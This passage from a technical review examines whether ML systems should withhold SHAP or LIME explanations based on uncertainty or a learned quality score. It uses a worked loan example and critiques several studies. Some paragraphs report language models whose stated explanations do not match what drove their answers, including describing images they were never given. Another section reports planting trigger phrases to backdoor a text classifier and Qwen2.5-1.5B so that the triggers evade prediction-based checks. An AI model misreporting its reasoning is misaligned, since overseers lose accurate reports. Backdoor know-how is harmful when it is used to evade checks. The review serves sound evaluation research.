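| C | 0.84 | 0.16 | no explanation |
| D | 0.69 | 0 | counterfactual |

B and C have the same aleatoric uncertainty and differ only in how much the models disagree about them. If the bank's two models had happened to make the same guess about C, its estimated epistemic uncertainty would have been 0.

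Zhu and colleagues use as the counterfactual the nearest training example whose recorded label differs from the prediction, without requiring the model to predict that label. This causes a problem for cases like B. Among the customers most like B, 27% did not repay. The nearest of them could be so close to B in income, history and debt that the bank's model would approve that person too. B would learn from this example that a similar borrower had defaulted, but not what would have changed the decision.

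### The evidence for the two tests

Zhu and colleagues tested their scheme on ten small public datasets of 150 to 596 records each. Their classifier predicts from the seven closest training cases. They measured how aleatoric uncertainty correlated with the distance to the counterfactual and with L for SHAP explanations. They then repeated the SHAP test without the 30% of cases that had the highest epistemic uncertainty. The table shows their rank correlations, averaged over the ten datasets.

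| How they estimated aleatoric uncertainty | Distance to counterfactual | SHAP instability, all cases | SHAP instability, after removing 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels of the nearest neighbours | -0.69 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Distance to the centre of each class | -0.40 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Entropy in a random forest | -0.18 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

The strong correlation of -0.69 follows almost directly from how the nearest-neighbour estimate is calculated. The estimate is high when the closest training cases have different labels, so a case with a different label must be nearby. The forest estimate is not tied to distance in this way, and its correlation was much weaker and had the wrong sign on two datasets. Zhu and colleagues treat a short distance as a sign of a robust counterfactual, but the retraining experiments by Forel and colleagues suggest the opposite, since the closest counterfactuals were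 often the ones that failed.

The SHAP correlations only weakly support the idea that explanations are less stable where classes overlap. The type of classifier may be part of the reason. The confidence of a nearest-neighbour classifier with seven neighbours changes in steps of one seventh. Where all the neighbours agree, small changes to the input don't change the output. In a mixed area, though, a small change can replace one neighbour with another and make the output jump, which doesn't happen with the loan model.

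Removing the cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty had inconsistent effects. On a wine dataset, the correlation with the nearest-neighbour estimate rose from -0.31 to 0.52, but on breast-cancer data, the correlation with the forest estimate fell from 0.36 to 0.07. Even where the correlation rose, this does not show that the removed explanations were bad.

The direct evidence for withholding explanations is weaker. Zhu and colleagues plot how many explanations the system rejects at each threshold for a dataset of glass samples and for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A stricter threshold necessarily rejects more explanations, but the plots do not show whether the remaining ones are more reliable. Their only other evidence is the most uncertain case in each dataset. The glass sample was an outlier on the two features that SHAP ranked highest, and the digit's counterfactual made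 no sense. Both are plausible examples of explanations to withhold, but two extreme cases are not enough to determine where to put the threshold.

The scheme also needs separate estimates of the two uncertainties, which are hard to get. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that two common methods, including the entropy calculation above, failed to separate them. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) also found that the entropy calculation performed poorly in practice. A measure based on distance from the training data did better in one respect. It was unrelated to how much human annotators disagreed about an image, so it could serve as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty alone.

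### Uncertainty Gating

Mikriukov and colleagues use only epistemic uncertainty, which they estimate as the variance of the predicted probability across several versions of a model. For a random forest, the versions are its 100 trees. For a neural network, they run the input through the network 50 times, switching off random parts each time. For gradient-boosted trees, they use a separate random forest because estimating the variance directly would take too much computation.

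This variance may not be purely epistemic. In a forest of deep trees, most trees give a probability close to 0 or 1. If 73% of them vote to approve B, the variance is about 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.20, no matter how many customers like B the bank has had. The variance is highest when the vote is evenly split and falls as the majority grows, so it ranks cases in the same order as confidence. The trees in these experiments had up to 15 levels, deep enough for this to matter. The results may therefore partly support an ordinary confidence threshold, which Mikriukov and colleagues did not test. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) grouped cases by confidence and found that repeated SHAP runs generally differed more for uncertain predictions, although high confidence did not guarantee agreement.

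Mikriukov and colleagues first added increasing amounts of noise to the data and found that average uncertainty rose as the average stability of explanations fell. On photographs of tomato leaves, the rank correlation between the two across seven noise levels was -1.0. But one would expect noise to affect both averages, so this result does not show that uncertainty can be used to identify individual cases with unstable explanations.

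A better test divided the cases in three datasets (wine quality, dry bean varieties and rice varieties) into low, medium and high uncertainty before adding any noise. On all three datasets and at all three noise levels, SHAP rankings were slightly less stable in the medium group than in the low group, and much less stable in the high group. The large drop in stability occurred only in the most uncertain third, which suggests that a threshold should withhold a minority of explanations.

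Another experiment simulated withholding. It pooled 500 cases from each dataset at ten noise levels and counted an explanation as stable if Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair, was at least 0.7. For the seven features in the rice data, a τ of at least 0.7 means that at most three of the 21 pairs changed order. The table gives the selective risk, which is the share of unstable explanations among those shown. The first row is calculated from the precision and recall that Mikriukov and colleagues report.

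| Share withheld | Wine quality | Dry bean | Rice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36% | 19% | 12% |
| 10% | 35% | 11% | 6% |
| 30% | 31% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 27% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 90% | 7% | 0% | 0% |

On the bean and rice data, withholding explanations for the most uncertain 30% of predictions removed nearly all the unstable explanations, along with 15% of the stable ones for beans and 20% for rice. The same rule barely helped on the wine data. Mikriukov and colleagues attribute this to subjective quality ratings, which leave the model about equally uncertain in every case. They suggest checking how much uncertainty varies between cases before using it to withhold explanations, and setting the threshold separately for each dataset.

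The pooled figures probably overstate the method's benefit, because uncertainty was measured after the noise was added. Some of the method's success may come from detecting heavily distorted inputs rather than cases that are hard to explain. The benefit was also smaller for LIME on a neural network. Withholding half of the explanations raised the average τ from 0.635 to 0.692 on the bean data and from 0.751 to 0.811 on the rice data, but lowered it from 0.747 to 0.725 on the wine data.

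### Whether uncertain explanations are less faithful

A stable explanation can still misidentify the features that matter to the model, so Mikriukov and colleagues also tested whether SHAP's explanations were faithful. They replaced the one to five features that SHAP ranked highest with their median values and measured the squared change in the model's log-odds. The change was much larger for the 50 least uncertain cases than for the 50 most uncertain ones, and they conclude that explanations of low-uncertainty predictions are more faithful.

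The loan model shows why this doesn't follow. Its log-odds are S. Replacing A's income with the average lowers S by 2.0, and replacing B's lowers it by 1.0, so the squared changes are 4 and 1. The test would rate A's explanation as far more faithful, even though both attributions predicted the change exactly. Confident cases tend to have larger contributions, so removing their top features has a larger effect. A fairer test would compare each attribution's predicted change with the actual change.

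A further experiment added columns of random noise to the data and retrained the models. SHAP assigned more of its total attribution to these columns when uncertainty was high. This is good evidence that uncertain predictions depend more on irrelevant patterns. But if a model uses the noise, a faithful attribution should show that. The fault is then in the prediction, and withholding the explanation would hide a useful warning from anyone checking the model.

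### More effort instead of no explanation

Mikriukov and colleagues propose two uses for the uncertainty estimate. If every case needs an explanation, the system can use a cheap method for the certain cases and a more thorough one for the rest. If computing time is limited, it can leave the uncertain cases unexplained. In that case, the computation relative to explaining everything is

q = m/d + (1 - ν),

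where m is the number of model runs needed to estimate uncertainty, d is the number needed for an explanation, and ν is the share withheld. With 50 runs for the uncertainty estimate, 5,000 for LIME and half of the explanations withheld, q is 0.01 + 0.5 = 0.51. The saving matters less for fast methods such as TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree models, and they say that filtering may then add needless complexity.

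Routing uncertain cases to a more thorough method puts the most effort into explaining them, whereas withholding puts in none. For C, extra effort would be wasted, because no number of LIME samples would settle whether income or debt matters more when the two models differ. The experiments measured the effect of withholding. Mikriukov and colleagues infer from the same pattern that routing would work, but the experiments do not show that a more thorough method makes the uncertain explanations reliable.

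### Low-confidence explanations that still help

Users may still be better off with an explanation than without one, even if uncertain predictions have worse explanations. Evidence for this comes from language models, which can explain their answers in words. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and had them explain each answer and rate their confidence as high, medium or low. Five language models acting as observers then predicted, with and without the explanation, how the original model would answer a similar question, such as one about a patient who differed in one or two features. A faithful explanation should make these predictions more accurate.

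| Stated confidence | Observers' accuracy without explanation | With explanation | Gain, in points | Original answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 67.4% | 79.4% | 11.9 | 57.3% |
| Medium | 68.6% | 78.8% | 10.2 | 58.1% |
| Low | 59.4% | 63.9% | 4.5 | 67.8% |

High-confidence explanations eliminated about 37% of the observers' errors, and low-confidence ones about 11%. For all the proprietary models, from the Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 families, the gain was larger at high confidence than at medium. Results for the open models were mixed. Oddly, answers given with low confidence were right more often, so stated confidence indicated how faithful an explanation was but not whether the answer was correct.

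Withholding every low-confidence explanation would have lowered the observers' accuracy from 63.9% to 59.4%. A designer should therefore compare low-confidence explanations with no explanation, as well as with high-confidence ones. Studies that measure only stability don't provide this comparison. An attribution that ranks two features in a different order on each run may still correctly identify both as more important than the other ten.

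The result is less certain for any single model. The models rated their confidence as low in only 2% of cases, and for most of the proprietary models that did so, the data are consistent with no gain. An average gain can also hide harmful explanations. Across all confidence levels, about 6% to 9% of explanations from the larger proprietary models that Mayne and colleagues list led all five observers to the wrong prediction.

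The observers were also predicting what a model would do, while a doctor or loan officer has to decide whether to accept its answer. An explanation can help someone predict the model's answer and still make a wrong answer more persuasive. Filtering by stated confidence would be a poor way to prevent that, because showing only high-confidence explanations would have left out the answers that were most often correct.

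## Confident predictions with unreliable explanations

An input threshold checks only the model's confidence, so the explanations that pass can still change from one run to the next. They can also give a reason that no bank should act on, however confident the model is.

### Saturation

The sigmoid function flattens as confidence approaches 1, which is known as saturation. The gradient of the loan model's confidence, meaning how fast the confidence changes with each feature, is

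p(1 - p) · (2, 1, -1),

where p is the confidence in approval and the numbers in brackets are the weights on income, history and debt. The factor p(1 - p) is 0.25 at a confidence of 0.5 and 0.0099 at 0.99, about 25 times smaller.

| Confidence in approval | Income | History | Debt | Gap between income and history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | -0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.953 (applicant A) | 0.090 | 0.045 | -0.045 | 0.045 |
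| 0.99 | 0.0198 | 0.0099 | -0.0099 | 0.0099 |

Some attribution methods score features by this gradient. Suppose their estimates can be wrong by 0.006 in either direction. At a confidence of 0.5, the error doesn't change the ranking. At 0.99, the method could rank the features in the wrong order by scoring income at 0.0138 and history at 0.0159.

Saturation shrinks all the gradients by the same factor, so it does not reorder features by itself. The order changes only if the errors do not shrink too. Errors from rounding or random sampling may stay the same size, but noise in the applicant's data cannot reorder this model's gradients, because their ratios are the same everywhere. As with instability near the boundary, the bank can avoid the problem by explaining S.

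SHAP compares an applicant's prediction with the average prediction instead of measuring a slope, so saturation affects it less directly. If the average confidence is 0.5, the contributions to A's confidence add up to about 0.45. At a bank where the average is 0.93, the contributions for an applicant at 0.97 add up to only 0.04. If the individual contributions are small as well, minor sampling errors can change their ranking.

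### Repeated SHAP runs on the same case

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* measures how often this happens. SHAP fills in missing features with values from a background sample of the training data, and practical versions test only some of the possible groups of features, so two runs on the same applicant can give different results. The study used five types of model and four datasets, three about credit or income and one about diabetes. It kept each trained model fixed, ran SHAP five times with different background samples, usually of 100 people, and compared all ten pairs of runs. SHAP explained the models' probabilities, so saturation could contribute to the differences.

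The main measure compares the three top-ranked features in two runs. It is

1 - (features in both lists)/(features in either list),

which is 0 if the lists contain the same features, 0.5 if one feature differs and 1 if all three do. For comparison, the study generated pairs of rankings by randomly scrambling a common order, and used the average distance between them as a baseline.

Predictions counted as certain if the probability was at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, and as uncertain if it was between 0.4 and 0.6. SHAP values varied more for the uncertain group, which partly supports the usual view, but many certain predictions had rank differences near or above the baseline. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of consumer borrowers, several types of model had rank differences at least as large for certain predictions as for uncertain ones. A possible reason is that the SHAP values shrink along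 with their fluctuations, so small fluctuations can still change the order.

In an extreme example from German Credit, a neural network classified an applicant as a bad risk with a confidence of 0.94. The table lists four of the features that appeared in the top three in at least one run.

| Feature | Median SHAP value | Range over five runs | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
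| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 |
| Duration of the loan | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 |

No two runs agreed on the top three features. Depending on the run, the bank could have told this person that existing credits were a main reason for the refusal, or not mentioned them. This is an extreme case, since the typical applicant in the dataset had three features that each reached the top three in at least four of the five runs.

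The baseline comparison also sounds worse than it is, because the baseline scrambles rankings only mildly. The study chose the amount of scrambling to match the variation in the SHAP results, so many results would be expected to fall near the baseline. In the main comparisons, a single changed feature in the top three was enough to exceed it. The raw frequencies are easier to interpret. With the same type of neural network, the top-ranked feature changed at least once in five runs for 8.1% of German Credit cases and 67.7% of Give Me Some Credit cases.

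Larger background samples reduce this instability. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with different top-three features fell from 49% with a background sample of 100 people to 19% with 1,600. Much of the instability therefore comes from the sampling, which a designer can improve without changing the classifier.

Near-ties cause the same problem without saturation. An applicant with an income of 1.2, a history of 1.1 and a debt of -1.1 has an S of 4.6 and a confidence of 0.99. History and low debt each contribute 1.1 to S, so the random background sample determines which one SHAP ranks second. The confidence score does not reflect this instability, but running SHAP several times would reveal it.

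### Confidence from meaningless pixels

A stable explanation can still show that the model's confidence has a poor basis. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, studied image classifiers that are confident because of patterns people cannot recognise. They call this overinterpretation.

They looked for sufficient input subsets, which here are small groups of pixels that are enough on their own for the classifier to reach a confidence threshold. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the threshold was 0.99 and the subsets covered less than 5% of the image on average. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and many more classes, the threshold was 0.9 and the average subset covered 9.14%. In a photograph of a pizza, the pixels were mostly on the plate and the table behind it.

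Carter and colleagues then showed four people 100 CIFAR-10 images with only 5% of the pixels left. The participants classified 19.2% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people who see whole images. The networks did as well on these fragments as on full images. ResNet20, for example, got 92.5% right in both cases. On average, the networks were slightly more confident about the fragments.

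Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the fragments alone to test whether the fragments contained real patterns. The new ResNet20 networks classified 92.5% of the test fragments correctly. Carter and colleagues conclude that the patterns are real regularities in the dataset, which a network can learn without learning what a cat or a ship looks like. The experiment may overstate this, because the original network had selected the pixels that best supported its own answer, and the choice of pixels could itself indicate that answer. With randomly selected pixels, accuracy was about 50%, still five times better than guessing.

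A confidence threshold of 0.99 would not have withheld any of the CIFAR-10 explanations, because Carter and colleagues computed them only for images that the networks classified with at least that confidence. Changing the model worked better, but it only partly solved the problem. Averaging several networks and using input dropout, which blanks out a random 20% of the pixels during training and testing, both led to larger subsets of pixels. Dropout lowered ResNet20's accuracy on ordinary images from 92.5% to 91.0% but raised it from 69.4% to 75.5% on images with added noise, blur and similar damage.

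### Faithful explanations of bad reasons

If a network relies on the table to identify a pizza, a faithful explanation should highlight the table. Carter and colleagues warn that methods designed to give sensible-looking explanations can make people think a model works as intended when it does not. Their own method proves that the network reaches 0.99 confidence on certain pixels alone, but not that it relied on those pixels when it classified the whole image.

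A lender can have the same problem. Suppose a bank's records come from two branches, and staff at one of them turned away risky customers before they applied. A model trained on these records might weight the branch heavily and approve someone with a confidence of 0.95 mainly for that reason. An attribution that ranked the branch first would be faithful, even though the branch is a bad reason to approve a loan. An attribution that ranked income first would look more reasonable but be unfaithful. The bank would need a better model to fix the bad reason and a better explanation method to fix the unfaithful attribution. An input threshold of 0.8 would let both attributions through because the model's confidence is above it.

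It can be hard to tell from an attribution which problem is present. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. One version had a faint watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, another had it on half of each, and the third had none. Networks trained on the first version learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. Their AUROC, the chance of scoring a random dog above a random cat, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on photographs where the watermark no longer indicated the class.

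All five attribution methods that Clark and colleagues tested highlighted the watermark for every network, including those trained on images without one. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the methods gave to that area, while its usefulness as a clue in training explained at most 3%. An edge-detection filter, which does not use the network, produced similar pictures.

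The attributions may still have been faithful, because the watermark slightly affected even the networks trained without it, whose AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test images contained it. But an auditor who saw a highlighted watermark could not have told whether the network had learned the shortcut.

The evidence of unfaithfulness is stronger for models that explain their answers in words. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that answer medical questions about images. In 38% to 43% of responses, the model made claims about what the image showed but gave the same answer whatever the image was, so those claims can hardly have been the reason for the answer. For a model trained by reinforcement learning on images, the answer stayed the same in 60.9% of the responses that contained such claims.

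*MIRAGE* (2026) reports that leading models confidently describe number plates and expiry dates in images they were never given. It also reports that a small model trained only on the text of questions and answers outperformed the leading image-reading models and human radiologists on a chest X-ray test. High accuracy on such a test is therefore no evidence that a model used the X-ray, even when its explanation describes one.

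### What tests of predictions cannot detect

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove that testing predictions cannot reveal some faults. They consider every quantity that a tester can calculate from the inputs X, the true outcomes Y and the model's outputs f(X) on the test data. These include accuracy, calibration, confidence and conformal coverage, which is the share of cases in which the set of classes from conformal prediction contains the true one.

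Their separation theorem states that for any β between 0 and 1 and any γ between 0 and 0.5, there are two models, a test population and a later population for which:

- every such quantity is identical for the two models on the test population
- the explanation fidelity of one model is 1, while that of the other is at most 1 - β
- the second model's accuracy on the later population is lower by at least γ.

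The proof adds a feature that is always zero in the test population. In the loan model, this could be a flag v for a new type of employment contract that none of the bank's past customers had. A second model with the score S - 8v would give everyone in the records the same score as the original, so no statistic based on those records can distinguish the two. But their scores would differ by 8 for any applicant with the new contract. If A had one, the second model's score would be 3 - 8 = -5, and it would refuse A with a confidence of 0.993, which would pass almost any input threshold.

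In a numerical check, Shakhovska and colleagues built two such models with identical predictions on the test data. The second model's fidelity was below 0.19, and accuracy on the later data was 0.82 for one model and 0.41 for the other. They also prove a version of the result for a feature that varies slightly in the test data instead of staying at zero. Even when the feature's standard deviation was as high as 0.1, conformal coverage differed by less than 0.005.

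In this theorem, "fidelity" measures how closely a model's sensitivity to each feature matches that of a reference model, here the reliable one. It does not mean faithfulness. The two loan models have weights of (2, 1, -1, 0) and (2, 1, -1, -8). By the cosine measure that Shakhovska and colleagues use in their experiments, the second model's fidelity is 0.29, but a faithful explanation of that model would report the -8. The theorem is therefore about models with a hidden bad reason, and it does not show that the explanations misdescribe them.

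A bank that added SHAP to its tests but used the same records would still miss the fault. SHAP would give v a contribution of zero for every past customer under both models, because v is zero for all of them and for everyone in the background sample. Inspecting the weights would reveal the -8.

A tester could also find the fault by setting v to 1 for applicant A and running the model again, which requires no access to the weights. The theorem does not cover this test because the altered applicant is not in the test population. Shakhovska and colleagues say that, under the theorem's restrictions, models with inaccessible internals cannot be certified against such faults. Those restrictions do not apply to a tester who can submit invented cases, but the tester would still need to guess which feature to change.

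The theorem shows that such a pair of models can exist, but not that such pairs are common. Shakhovska and colleagues give a more realistic example, an experiment on 30,066 messages from Telegram channels about war, in which a classifier predicted which messages would be widely forwarded. They planted a rare phrase in some of the widely forwarded training messages, so the classifier learned to treat it as a sign of popularity. When they planted the phrase most often, adding it to other messages made the classifier mark 88% of them as popular, up from 28%. Conformal coverage stayed at about 0.90, and accuracy on validation data rose from 0.73 to 0.89 because the phrase made the task easier.

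The distance between the classifier's weights and the reference weights rose from 0.10 to 0.18 and was correlated with the success of the attack. Shakhovska and colleagues treat this as evidence that checking explanations reveals problems that checking predictions misses. However, they had set the maximum acceptable distance at 0.20, so the classifier would have passed their own check.

The check did work when training data were scarce. With 300 training messages instead of 4,000, the distance rose from 0.13 to 0.33, well over the limit, while coverage was still 0.91. The predictions looked acceptable, but the classifier was relying on a noticeably different mix of features.

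A test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, was less encouraging. Planting a trigger phrase in 20% of one class raised the attack's success rate from 39% to 99%, and coverage again barely changed. This time the explanations did not reveal the attack either, because Shakhovska and colleagues computed them only on messages without the phrase. SHAP would miss the new employment contract for the same reason.

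### Overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs

An input threshold also fails when the classifier's confidence is wrong, which is a particular risk when the inputs differ from the training data. The Telegram classifier, trained on messages from January, became less reliable as the news changed, and its rate of confident errors rose from 2% to 9% by May. A threshold set in January would have let through the explanations of many of these errors.

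Damaged inputs can have the same effect. In another experiment, Shakhovska and colleagues combined two classifiers for Reddit posts, one using the text and the other using data about the author and community, and then degraded the text. Giving more weight to the more confident classifier led to an error rate of 0.45, no better than a plain average, because the text classifier stayed confident when it was wrong. Their alternative, which gave less weight to a classifier whose inputs had drifted from the training data, had an error rate of 0.31. Drift can be measured without knowing the true outcomes, so a bank could use it alongside a confidence threshold.

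Recalibration can reduce overconfidence, but it helps an input threshold less than one might expect. Temperature scaling, a common method, divides the score by a constant T before applying the sigmoid function. The designer chooses T so that confidence matches the observed frequencies on held-out data. If T is 1.5, confidence in approval falls from 0.731 to 0.661 for B and from 0.769 to 0.690 for C. For the applicant in the extreme corner, with an S of 8, it falls from 0.9997 to 0.995.

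Every confidence score falls, but with two classes the order stays the same, so C still ranks above B. A bank that explains the most confident 60% of its decisions will therefore explain the same decisions as before.

### Recalibrating the model for its explanations

Recalibration may do more to improve the explanations themselves. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) found in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* that models are often badly calibrated on the altered inputs that SHAP and LIME use. Ordinary temperature scaling does not reliably help, because it sets the temperature using unaltered inputs. Their method, ReCalX, chooses the temperature according to the share of features altered.

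The table shows the largest calibration error at any level of alteration. A lower number is better.

| Model and data | No recalibration | Temperature scaling | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, photographs | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| ViT, photographs | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| Simple neural network, credit data | 0.476 | 0.596 | 0.053 |
| ResNet for tables, credit data | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.077 |

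Temperature scaling reduced the error for ResNet50 but increased it for the other three models. ReCalX reduced the error for all four, though only slightly for one of them. It also made explanations more stable. For the image classifier ViT, the average change in LIME's explanations after a tiny change to the input fell from 1.50 to 1.16. Neither method changes the predicted class.

Decker and colleagues also tested whether ReCalX identifies important features better. They removed the features SHAP ranked highest and retrained the model. On an electricity dataset, removing the top three raised the model's loss by 33% with ReCalX and 24% without it. This shows that ReCalX found features with more information about the outcome. However, the original model may not have used those features, and ReCalX explains adjusted outputs that the original model did not produce. That could make the explanation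 less faithful for a person who wants to know why the bank refused a loan.

Their theoretical case is weaker than their experiments. They prove that, with a probability of at least 1 - δ, the average squared difference between an explanation and the one a perfectly calibrated model would give is at most

2·(largest calibration error) + √(8·ln(1/δ)).

For a probability of 95%, the second term alone is 4.9. Shapley values for a probability lie between -1 and 1, so the squared difference between two of them is at most 4. The bound therefore guarantees nothing at that level, even if the calibration error is zero.

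ReCalX would not help with applicant C either, because it sets each T using altered copies of held-out cases, and the bank has hardly any cases like C.

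## Withholding by estimated explanation quality

A quality threshold applies to a score for the explanation instead of the prediction. In principle, it can catch faults that an input threshold misses, such as a SHAP ranking that changes from run to run even though the classifier is confident. Quality is hard to estimate, however, because there is no correct explanation to compare with when a new case arrives.

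### How REX scores an explanation

REX, the method of Stradiotti and colleagues, trains a second classifier φ, called the rejector, to estimate whether an explanation is good. For an input x, the combined system returns

- nothing, if φ(x, f, e) < τ
- the prediction f(x) and the explanation e(f, x), otherwise.

Here f is the original classifier, e is the explanation method and τ is the quality threshold. The rule does not use the classifier's confidence, so REX could withhold the explanation for A's approval, made with confidence 0.953, and show the one for B's.

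The rejector's inputs are the attribution scores and two measurements of the explanation. For stability, Stradiotti and colleagues generate ten explanations of the same prediction and average the correlations between them. For faithfulness, they run two tests. One alters the features with an attribution of zero, which should barely change the prediction, and the other alters the remaining features, which should change it a lot. The scores are

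sufficiency = e^(-average change), necessity = 1 - e^(-average change),

and faithfulness is their harmonic mean.

This measure of faithfulness depends partly on confidence. Suppose the test sets the loan model's features to their averages. None of A's attributions is zero, so sufficiency is 1. Confidence in A's approval falls from 0.953 to 0.5, which gives a necessity of 0.36 and a faithfulness of 0.53. Confidence in B's approval falls from 0.731 to 0.5, so B's faithfulness is only 0.34, although both sets of attributions are exact. A rejector that uses this measure could penalise B's explanation merely because the decision was close.

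### Human labels and extra training data

The rejector learns from explanations that people have labelled as good or bad. The labellers can also flag individual features whose scores look wrong, and REX uses these flags to create extra training data. Suppose a loan officer accepts B's attribution of +1.0 for income, +0.4 for history and -0.4 for debt, but flags the score for history. REX makes copies in which only the history score varies, such as +0.3 or +0.6, and labels them as good. If the officer had rejected the attribution, REX would have kept the flagged history score, varied the income and debt scores instead, and labelled the copies as bad.

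The reasoning is that a good explanation stays good when its wrong scores are changed, and a bad one stays bad when its right scores are changed. This is reasonable for small changes, but an officer who tolerated a score of +0.4 for history might not tolerate +3. In the experiments, the extra data improved results by about 2% on average.

Stradiotti and colleagues suggest two ways to set τ. One is to fix the share of cases to reject, for example at 5% if staff can review 50 of 1,000 applications a day. The other is to set that share equal to the proportion of bad explanations in the training data. Neither method ensures that the explanations shown are good, because that also depends on how well the rejector ranks them.

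### REX and confidence on five datasets

To test REX, Stradiotti and colleagues used a linear classifier on each of five datasets and explained its predictions with SHAP. They counted an explanation as high quality only if it looked plausible and was in neither the least faithful 10% nor the least stable 10%. They assessed plausibility with a formula in the main experiment and with a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, in another version, without using expert judgments.

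The table gives the AUROC, which here is the chance that a method scores a random high-quality explanation above a random low-quality one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Dataset | Low quality, by formula | Confidence (formula) | REX (formula) | Confidence (language model) | REX (language model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast-cancer surgery | 33% | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
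| Sleep stage | 60% | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| CelebA, photographs of faces | 33% | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Adult, census records | 27% | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| COMPAS, criminal defendants | 43% | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

REX ranked explanations better than confidence did on every dataset. It also did better than three other methods, two of which reject unusual inputs or unusual explanations. The third adapts PASTA, a model trained on human ratings of explanations.

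The sleep-stage result is the strongest evidence against input thresholds. The classifier used brain recordings to decide whether a person was asleep, and its more confident predictions tended to have worse explanations. An input threshold would therefore have withheld mostly good explanations and shown mostly bad ones. Reversing the confidence ranking would have given an AUROC of 0.76, almost the same as REX's 0.77, without any labels. The ranking was also backwards when Stradiotti and colleagues used LIME instead of SHAP, with an AUROC of 0.37. However, all these results come from one dataset and a classifier with only 100 training examples, so they don't show how often confidence ranks explanations backwards.

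Even perfect ranking would not have made the sleep-stage explanations reliable, because the experiments rejected at most 25% of cases. If 60 of every 100 explanations are bad and a perfect rejector removes 25 of the bad ones, 35 of the remaining 75 are still bad, a selective risk of 47%.

### What the simulated labels reward

The plausibility formula uses lists of features that should or should not matter. For COMPAS, an explanation was plausible only if sex and race both had attribution scores of exactly zero. For Adult, at least two of sex, race and native country had to score zero, so an explanation could pass even if race had a large score. For sleep stages, at least three of four standard ratios of brain activity had to have a nonzero score, whatever its size or direction.

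REX receives the attributions, the faithfulness and the stability as inputs. The label can be calculated entirely from these, so applying the formula directly would score 1.0. The 0.99 on COMPAS therefore shows that REX can learn a simple rule from several hundred examples. It is weak evidence about how well REX would learn an expert's judgment, and the score fell to 0.70 when the language model judged plausibility.

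An earlier version, from 2025, called the method ULER and simulated the expert differently, labelling an explanation as low quality if its correlation with the explanation of a second model, a random forest, was below 0.25. This rule can penalise a faithful explanation of the linear classifier because the two models work differently. Confidence also did badly with these labels, scoring 0.46 on credit-card data compared with 0.87 for ULER.

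The linear classifier also makes withholding look more necessary than it is. SHAP has an exact formula for linear models with independent features, but the experiments estimated the attributions from 100 samples. Using the formula or taking more samples could have fixed some of the unstable explanations that REX learned to reject. The classifiers also varied in quality. The one for breast-cancer surgery had a balanced accuracy of 0.553, where guessing gives 0.5, so even a perfect explanation of it would be of little use to a doctor.

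### The football study

For a test with real people, Stradiotti and colleagues trained an XGBoost model to estimate the probability that a shot in football would result in a goal. They generated SHAP explanations for 1,050 shots and paid people who watch and play football to rate them, collecting five ratings for each explanation. Participants saw the players' positions, the predicted probability and an arrow for each of five features, such as the distance to the goal, and rated from 1 to 5 how consistent the explanation was with the one they would give. Explanations with an average rating below 3 counted as low quality.

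In the 2025 version, ULER had an AUROC of 0.63 and the adapted form of PASTA had 0.51, about the same as guessing. In the later revision, Stradiotti and colleagues report that REX did significantly better than every competing method, including confidence. Still, 0.63 is a modest success. Suppose 30% of explanations are bad, and the scores of good and bad explanations follow bell curves of equal width. Withholding a quarter of the explanations would then lower the share of bad ones among those shown from 30% to about 26% with an AUROC of 0.63, and to about 11% with the 0.94 that REX achieved on Adult.

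Stradiotti and colleagues also removed the hardest cases, the explanations whose ratings varied too much, which left 718 of the 1,050. In use, REX would have to score these as well. The researchers argue that labels from a single expert would be more consistent, which seems likely, but REX would then learn that expert's opinions, including any mistaken ones.

### When plausible explanations get through

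The football ratings measure whether people agree with an explanation, not whether it is faithful. A rejector trained on them will favour explanations that match what people already believe. The bank's model in the previous section approved applicants mainly because of their branch. Loan officers would probably give a bad label to an attribution that ranked the branch first, so the rejector would learn to block it and to pass an unfaithful attribution that ranked income first.

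REX's faithfulness measurement is meant to prevent this, but it may not be enough. In the main experiment, the faithfulness test could fail only 10% of explanations, but on COMPAS at least 23% of all explanations counted as low quality because of low plausibility alone. If the COMPAS classifier does use race, REX would reject the faithful explanations that reveal this.

Since REX withholds the prediction too, an expert would then decide the case, and the defendant would not receive a score based on race. That is a good outcome if the expert knows why REX referred the case. If a designer changed REX to withhold only the explanation, people would still use the biased score but would no longer see the evidence of bias. Keeping separate scores for faithfulness and plausibility would be safer. An explanation that is faithful but implausible should go to whoever maintains the model, because the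 model probably needs fixing.

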